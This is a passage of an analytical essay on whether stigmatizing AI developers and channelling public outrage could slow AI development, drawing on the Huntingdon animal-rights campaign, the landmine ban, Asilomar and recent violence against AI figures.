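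The campaign that most resembles Miller's plan to cut off an industry's money and suppliers began in Britain in 1999. Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty wanted to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a company that tested drugs and chemicals on animals. Its supporters targeted Huntingdon's staff, banks, insurers, auditors and customers. Some of this was ordinary protest, but some supporters sent threats and set fire to cars, and in 2001 attackers beat the managing director outside his home. Many of the companies that did business with Huntingdon gave in. In 2005 the New York Stock Exchange postponed Huntingdon's listing at the last minute.

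The campaign against Huntingdon shows that chokepoints exist and that fear can close them faster than disgust can. But a government can reopen them. When no commercial bank would serve Huntingdon, the Bank of England gave it an account. Parliament passed a law in 2005 against intimidating the suppliers of animal research, and courts in Britain and the United States imprisoned the campaign's leaders. The campaign closed down in 2014, while the company was still operating. A government that did this much for a medium-sized testing firm would probably do more for an AI company it considered essential to national security.

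Intimidation has worked better on individuals. Dario Ringach, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave up his research on monkeys in 2006 after activists harassed him and his family. Others kept going, and some began to defend animal research in public for the first time. If threats drove out AI researchers, the ones who left might not be the ones doing the most dangerous work. A company under threat also has good reason to hide its staff and buildings, which would make it harder for outsiders to find out what it is doing.

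### How the authorities have responded

After the attack on Altman's home, the US attorney in San Francisco said his office would treat it as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Federal law defines domestic terrorism but doesn't make it a general crime, so prosecutors use other charges. The label can still lengthen a prison sentence. The defense called the case "a property crime, at best", according to the Associated Press (2026), and accused prosecutors of overcharging the case to please Altman. Prosecutors called the accusation of special treatment offensive and said it was luck that nobody died.

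A broader label, "anti-technology extremism", comes from research on terrorism. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote the first academic book on the subject, found this extremism among violent anarchists, people who attack industry on behalf of nature, and ecofascists. All three see technology as one vast machine that people must dismantle completely. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* argues that AI is now producing a separate worldview that could lead to violence on its own.

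The label helps investigators see what a bombing in Mexico and a shooting in Italy had in common, but it fits the politics of AI badly. A farmer who objects to a data center next door may be happy with the machinery on his farm, and many people who want to pause AGI development work with computers and are enthusiastic about most other technology. Officials who apply a term for bombers to these people may treat an opinion as a warning sign. Veilleux-Lepage himself says that skepticism about AI is not a mark of extremism and that many of the grievances are legitimate. He warns that treating opposition as a security threat would probably speed up the move toward violence by confirming that the legitimate channels are closed.

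Several groups want the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, as it already does dams and hospitals. Boguslaw (2026) writes in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* that the designation would make it easier for AI companies and federal agencies to share information about American citizens. His sources expect the main result to be more surveillance of the industry's critics.

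Americans for Responsible Innovation called for the designation in August 2026, arguing that so many essential services now rely on AI that it needs protection of its own. Boguslaw presents the effort as an industry campaign, but the group usually argues for stricter rules on AI companies, and its president helped found the Public First network. The objection is that the designation might also permit keeping a file on everyone who speaks against a data center at a town meeting, though protecting the center from sabotage does not require this. Supporters could answer the objection by proposing limits on what companies may report.

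The treatment of earlier movements gives critics good reason to worry. After environmental and animal rights activists committed a series of arsons, the FBI made such activists a domestic terrorism priority. In 2010 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the bureau had opened some investigations of advocacy groups on weak grounds. It had also classified some nonviolent civil disobedience under "acts of terrorism", which put people on watch lists. The FBI had to investigate the arsons, but it also ended up watching people who had not committed any.

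### Can organized politics channel anger away from violence?

Advocates of a mass movement against AI reply that silence is more dangerous than protest. They argue that people are already angry about jobs and data centers, and that a few may turn to violence if nobody gives them something useful to do. An article in Transformer points out that activists have warned for decades that fossil fuels threaten civilization, yet oil executives have not faced the violence one would expect if such messages reliably radicalized people. The article suggests that organizing gives people a more structured outlet for their frustration than violence.

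The climate movement is a useful comparison because it also makes claims about the survival of humanity and blames companies. It has mostly stayed peaceful, although a far-left group in Germany sabotaged a Tesla factory out of opposition to Elon Musk, and American environmentalists burned buildings in earlier years. But the relative peace could have causes other than organization. Climate change is gradual, and its victims can rarely trace a loss to one company. Someone who expects a single laboratory to end the world within three years might feel more pressure to act immediately.

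The attack on Altman's home fits either view. Moreno-Gama had been in contact with a peaceful organization, and if the charges are true, that did not stop him. But posting 34 messages in a forum is a weaker tie than belonging to a group whose members know each other and would notice if one of them began to talk about killing. An organization can also tell its supporters what it will not tolerate, as PauseAI did, while an angry public with no organization has nobody to do so.

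If violence grows when legitimate channels seem closed, opponents of data centers should be less dangerous than people who fear that AI will cause extinction. Opponents of data centers can go to council meetings, and in 2026 they won nearly every local vote on the issue, but someone still fired at Gibson's house. People who fear extinction have no comparable vote to win, because no town can decide whether a company trains its next model.

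## Can outrage be directed so that it restrains a technology at lower cost?

Campaigners can choose whom to accuse, which other causes to join and what rule to ask for, though they cannot choose who hears them. People who want to slow AI disagree about all three choices.

### Whom to stigmatize

Miller has called for immediately stigmatizing everyone associated with developing AGI or superintelligence. He includes investors, lobbyists, people who defend the industry on social media, and safety staff at AI companies, whose work he regards as public relations. He exempts the makers of narrow AI, such as self-driving cars.

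He argues that campaigners can take away the admiration developers get for their jobs, though not their salaries, without waiting for an election or a treaty. He also thinks ordinary people judge individuals rather than market forces, so a warning that condemns nobody sounds insincere. Finally, he thinks polite persuasion has failed. Safety experts have talked with developers for a decade, and some joined the companies to change them from inside, but AI's abilities are growing faster than the means of controlling them.

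Under Miller's plan, developers could redeem themselves after months of shame and ostracism by exposing what their employers had done and joining the fight against superintelligence. But an employee has to work at a company for some time to learn anything worth exposing, and Miller's campaign would condemn her throughout. The phrase "associated with" also covers the people most likely to object to an unsafe release. His plan therefore depends on his belief that safety staff achieve almost nothing.

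One critic agreed that frontier developers should face serious social consequences but wanted to limit the stigma to people responsible for building AGI, since even people working to stop AI are in some sense associated with it. Miller largely agreed and wished there were better terms for the two parts of the industry. Campaigners may find it harder to teach the public whom to blame than the critic assumed, because responsibility is hard to define for a chip designer or an engineer who maintains a data center, and angry people often ignore such distinctions. For example, the vandals in Montreal attacked an institute whose founder is famous for warning about AI.

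Another participant thought campaigners should call the work evil, but rarely the worker. He quoted a story from the Talmud in which Beruriah tells her husband, Rabbi Meir, to pray for an end to sins, not to sinners. He argued that calling someone evil ends the conversation and makes it harder for that person to change sides gradually. Someone else added that an apology isn't enough after a mistaken accusation, because the accused may already have lost friends and other people's trust. Miller accepted that his approach would polarize people and said the time to do that was while the public still had some leverage. The distinction between work and worker may also mean little to a researcher who hears her job called an atrocity, because she can infer that the speaker thinks badly of her too.

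An alignment researcher at OpenAI joined the discussion and doubted that the tactic would work. By then, participants were debating whether the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann was evil or ordinary, and the researcher called the Nazi comparisons abhorrent. He said he worked at OpenAI because he took the risk seriously. He was open to talking with people who disagreed with him, but such comparisons didn't make him want to talk. He is only one person, and he had an obvious motive to say that stigma doesn't work. But someone who works on safety and reads his critics' arguments should be among the easiest developers to persuade.

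One participant opposed stigmatizing AI developers for now. When a small group calls a respected one evil, he argued, onlookers have to decide which of the two is bad or foolish, and both lose standing in what he called a "moral duel". In parts of India where most people are vegetarian, shunning meat eaters seems to deter people from eating meat, but where vegetarians are rare, it makes them look like fanatics. Warnings about AI also get much of their credibility from the AI scientists and even company heads who have signed them, so attacking these people could be especially wasteful. If campaigners had to blame someone, he would have them blame chief executives. He cited the suffragette Constance Lytton, who blamed political leaders and described policemen and prison guards as good people.

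Miller answered that people worried about AI are already a majority but don't know it, so the task is to make them aware of one another. His critic knew of a survey that supported this, in which 55 percent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and only 12 percent disagreed. But Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Many people who agree with a statement about extinction might therefore not take sides against AI developers over it.

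Campaigners also can't use the argument against a moral duel to judge when they have enough support to begin. British abolitionists organized against the slave trade in 1787, when it was an accepted part of the economy, and Parliament prohibited it twenty years later. After Miller listed slavery and other practices that he thought stigma had helped to end, his critic conceded that the idea might make sense and deserved more attention.

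The two sides also disagreed about who could apply the pressure, and each seems right about the weakness of the other's plan. One participant preferred boycotts of the big technology companies, because developers' friends are mostly other developers, who would stand by them. Miller thought hundreds of millions of people would never give up Gmail or Windows, and he hoped people who know developers personally would apply the pressure instead.

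### Just the right amount

In 2023, Miller hoped for "just the right amount" of stigma. A reader replied that nobody could control stigma that precisely and that campaigners shouldn't try. He compared softening the case against AI to the reluctance to say that Covid-19 might have come from a laboratory. He thought that shading the truth to manage the public's mood does more harm than telling it.

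A hypothetical example shows why outrage would be hard to calibrate. Suppose hostility toward AI developers follows a bell curve. People shun developers if their hostility is at least one standard deviation above today's average, and would attack one if it is at least five standard deviations above. A campaign then raises everyone's hostility by half a standard deviation. The share who shun developers about doubles, from 16 to 31 percent, but the share who would attack one grows roughly twelvefold, from about one in 3.5 million to one in 290,000.

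Real violence may not simply be a more extreme form of outrage. Support for political violence fell in the United States while opposition to data centers was growing, and mental illness may contribute more to violence than hostility does. But campaigners would still have trouble predicting the size of an outcry. In the phone mast example, one slightly more cautious parent made the difference between ten complaints and one. Campaigners have much more control over what they say than over how strongly the public reacts.

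### How broad a movement?

In March 2026 a protest in San Francisco called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple hundred people. Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for the advocacy group Humans First, doesn't think talk of extinction will ever draw a large crowd. He told Transformer that people will protest about jobs, surveillance, children and data centers. He calls these issues symptoms of a single disease, which is that a few investors and executives are gaining enormous power without answering to anyone.

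John Sherman, who lost his job over the words "burn them down", also wants to take what he calls side roads, meaning concerns other than extinction. He imagines an Ohio family in which the father is uneasy about AI at work, a data center is going up behind the school and a teenager spends hours with ChatGPT. He argues that a movement should appeal to all of them, because campaigners who talk only about extinction are "not getting anywhere". McCoy adds that Congress will pass some kind of AI law anyway, and that whoever is organized will shape it.

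Their plan assumes that people who join because of one problem will support a remedy for another. A limit on dangerous models would not bring back a lost job or lower anyone's electricity bill.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, the commentator Anton Leicht predicted that a broad movement would do more harm than good. He argued that useful AI policy keeps changing as the technology changes, but members of a mass movement commit themselves to specific demands and feel betrayed when leaders drop them. A campaign for safer roads can change its demands because everyone can see whether fewer people are dying, whereas nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Some apparent victories could be harmful, such as companies keeping their most advanced models for internal use instead of releasing them. More popular causes, such as hostility to big corporations,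 could then take over the movement.

Leicht also worried that if donors build a movement, politicians can dismiss even sincere callers as part of it. He thinks the Senate voted 99 to 1 against the ban on state AI laws because senators believed the public opposition was genuine. Opponents would also blame careful policy experts for whatever the most extreme protesters did, particularly if the same donors funded both. He recommends narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency, and he praises Encode, a youth organization that worked on laws against sexual images of children.

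Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, gave an example of Leicht's concern in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* He expected people who understand AI poorly to overwhelm any alliance, and mentioned the dispute over data centers' water use.

Events have since weakened part of Leicht's case. Opposition to data centers became a national movement within a year, and AI safety donors did not create it. The movement's critics still blamed foreign money, so staying out of mass politics doesn't protect a cause from that accusation. Campaigners now have to decide whether to work with a public that is already angry. Leicht's warning about conflicting aims is more persuasive, since most local opponents want the data center to go somewhere else or cover its own costs.

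PauseAI US tries to combine a broad membership with a narrow demand. Felix de Simone, one of its organizers, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions, chiefly a pause in developing AGI. Leicht himself says the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union succeeded by uniting people with very different motives around one policy. He thinks AI safety has no comparable goal. A pause could be one, though experts would still have to define a great deal, such as which systems it covers and how to check compliance.

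### Landmines, a rule that worked until governments feared invasion

Miller counts the landmine campaign among the successes of moral stigma. An antipersonnel mine explodes when a soldier or a child steps on it or trips a wire, and it can kill decades after a war. In 1992 six charities and human rights groups founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Survivors who had lost legs spoke at its events, and in January 1997 photographers followed Princess Diana through a minefield in Angola.

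The campaign demanded a total ban on antipersonnel mines that their victims set off. The eventual treaty lets armies use antivehicle mines and mines that a soldier detonates by remote control, so inspectors can usually tell whether a weapon is banned.

In 1997 Human Rights Watch put pressure on suppliers by naming 47 American companies that had helped make landmines or their parts and asking them to promise in writing to stop. Seventeen agreed, including Motorola. This resembles Miller's plan to stigmatize suppliers, but Human Rights Watch asked each company to give up one minor product and then left the company alone, whereas an AI company would have to give up its main business.

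United Nations talks had produced only weak limits on landmines because every government had to agree. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited any willing government to sign a full ban in Ottawa by the end of the next year, and 122 did. Treaty members have since destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), published by the anti-mine campaign ICBL-CMC. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped, including four that never joined the treaty (Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States).

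The United States followed most of the ban for more than twenty years without joining the treaty. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the country made no new mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and gave none away until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. The treaty can't explain all of this, since the American moratorium on exports began in 1992, before the treaty existed, and a country with such powerful aircraft had little need for mines. But the stigma probably made it easier for presidents to keep the policy. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that would let commanders use self-deactivating mines anywhere in the world.

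Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty that month, and Finland and Poland followed early in 2026. Abramson calls these withdrawals the largest exit from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. All five countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine.

Their officers had recently seen no need to leave. The commander of Latvia's armed forces said in January 2024 that more modern weapons could do the same job as mines. His Estonian counterpart told a parliamentary committee that December that the country could defend itself without leaving the treaty, and the Finnish military had said in 2022 that it did not consider mines critical. When Finland's prime minister announced the withdrawal, he said the country faced no immediate military threat.

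*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?* ("From dispensable to necessary?"), a study by the Swedish defense research agency FOI, attributes Finland's change of mind on landmines mainly to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine, along with political changes in Finland and the United States. Finland now plans to buy a million mines at €100 each, with production starting in 2028, according to *Finland’s Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push* (Zaghloul, 2026).

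Governments accepted the stigma against mines when they thought they could do without them, and five rejected it when they were no longer sure. This looks more like what Paul calls a tradition of non-use than a taboo. Other countries did little to punish the five. ICBL-CMC describes the public reaction of other members as relatively muted, and the members expressed "regret" at their annual meeting. A stigma that relies on shunning offenders is hard to sustain when the offenders are allies who fear a neighbor.

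The treaty still affected how the five countries left, as they gave six months' notice and publicly explained their reasons. It also makes it harder for countries still in the treaty to cooperate with them. Nordic Defence Sector's *FOI says that Finland’s mine reintroduction creates legal hurdles for Swedish forces* (2026) reports that Sweden's strict reading of the treaty prevents its troops from planning or operating alongside Finland's mines, although both countries are in NATO.

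Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). About half were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The treaty still has 162 members. Its history suggests that a norm can outlast the anger that produced it by decades, but that countries may abandon it if they believe a rival's weapons threaten their existence. Many supporters of rapid AI development describe competition with China in similar terms.

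### Asilomar, restraint before outrage

The scientists who first combined DNA from different organisms restrained themselves before the public was angry. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumors in rodents, and he put off the experiment after colleagues told him it could be dangerous. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to postpone several kinds of experiment, and nobody is known to have ignored the request.

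In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to end the pause and require stricter containment for riskier experiments, including the use of weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as scientists found less danger than they had feared.

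The pause avoided most of the harms considered here. Nobody had to call Berg evil, and the scientists could loosen the rules when the evidence changed. But they were a small group with few commercial interests, and many depended on the same government funder. They also had selfish reasons to agree, since lawyers at the conference had warned them about liability and many hoped to avoid regulation by outsiders. The meeting's agenda excluded biological weapons, and the Soviet Union went on to use the new techniques in its secret program. Scientists reacted to the warning about mirror life much as they had at Asilomar, but AI companies, which already had customers and rivals, ignored the 2023 call for a pause.

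Public anger came after Asilomar, in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments and Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held stormy hearings. The city council halted such work for several months and appointed a panel of residents, none of them experts in the field. The panel heard testimony from both sides and recommended allowing the research with some additional precautions. The council agreed, and Cambridge later became a center of the biotechnology industry. This is only one case, in a university city, but it suggests that an alarmed public doesn't have to produce bad policy, at least when residents have time, access to experts and the authority to decide.

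### Do the proposed safeguards work?

People who want to reduce the harm from outrage propose four main safeguards: condemning conduct instead of people, drawing a line that outsiders can check, correcting mistakes made by one's own side, and explicitly rejecting violence.

The best-known argument for condemning conduct rather than people comes from the criminologist John Braithwaite's *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989). He argued that shame prevents crime when a community condemns the act and then takes the offender back, and increases crime when it casts the offender out. Researchers in Canberra later randomly assigned offenders to court or to meetings based on this idea. Young violent offenders reoffended less after the meetings, but drunk drivers did not. These offenders had admitted what they did, while most AI developers don't think they have done anything wrong. The landmine campaign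 is more relevant evidence, because it offered companies and governments a clear way to stop being targets. Condemning conduct has some support, but nobody has tested it on AI developers.

There is better evidence for demanding limits that outsiders can check. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of declared chemical weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program under a treaty without inspectors. But campaigners can choose a limit that is easy to check yet misses much of the danger, such as the partial test ban, which allowed underground tests.

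AI makes this especially difficult, because the line would have to keep moving. Leicht thinks a movement built around a limit on the computing power used in training, such as one of about 10²⁵ operations, would already be out of date. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months, the limit would have to fall by a factor of eight every two years to keep prohibiting the same ability. A landmine ban written in 1997, by contrast, still covers the same weapon. A legislature could let a regulator update the number, but it is hard to stay outraged about a number that keeps changing.

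Correcting one's own side clearly helps the public get the facts right, but there is little evidence that it helps a campaign win. In the 1990s, the campaign against landmines often repeated an estimate that 110 million mines lay in the ground. The State Department lowered its own estimate to between 60 and 70 million in 1998, after the treaty had passed. The error did not prevent a ban and may have helped. The campaign, now ICBL-CMC, has since shown that a movement can report facts that reflect badly on a side it sympathizes with. It asks governments for corrections and reports signs that Ukraine, the country under attack, is making and using banned mines. This was easier for its members because their case against mines didn't depend on any one number or country.

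A peaceful campaign loses almost nothing by rejecting violence, and experiments suggest that moderate groups benefit when the public can tell them apart from violent ones. It is much less certain that a public statement against violence prevents attacks. PauseAI forbids its members to do anything illegal, but the man accused of attacking Altman's home was not a member.

An organization can do more to prevent violence by someone it knows. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices because of a purported threat by an activist from the group Stop AI. Stop AI said it had already expelled him after he assaulted another member and renounced nonviolence, and had warned the police and AI companies about him. Nobody can tell whether the warning prevented an attack, but it gave the police a name and a reason to look for him, which a general condemnation of violence could not have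 done.
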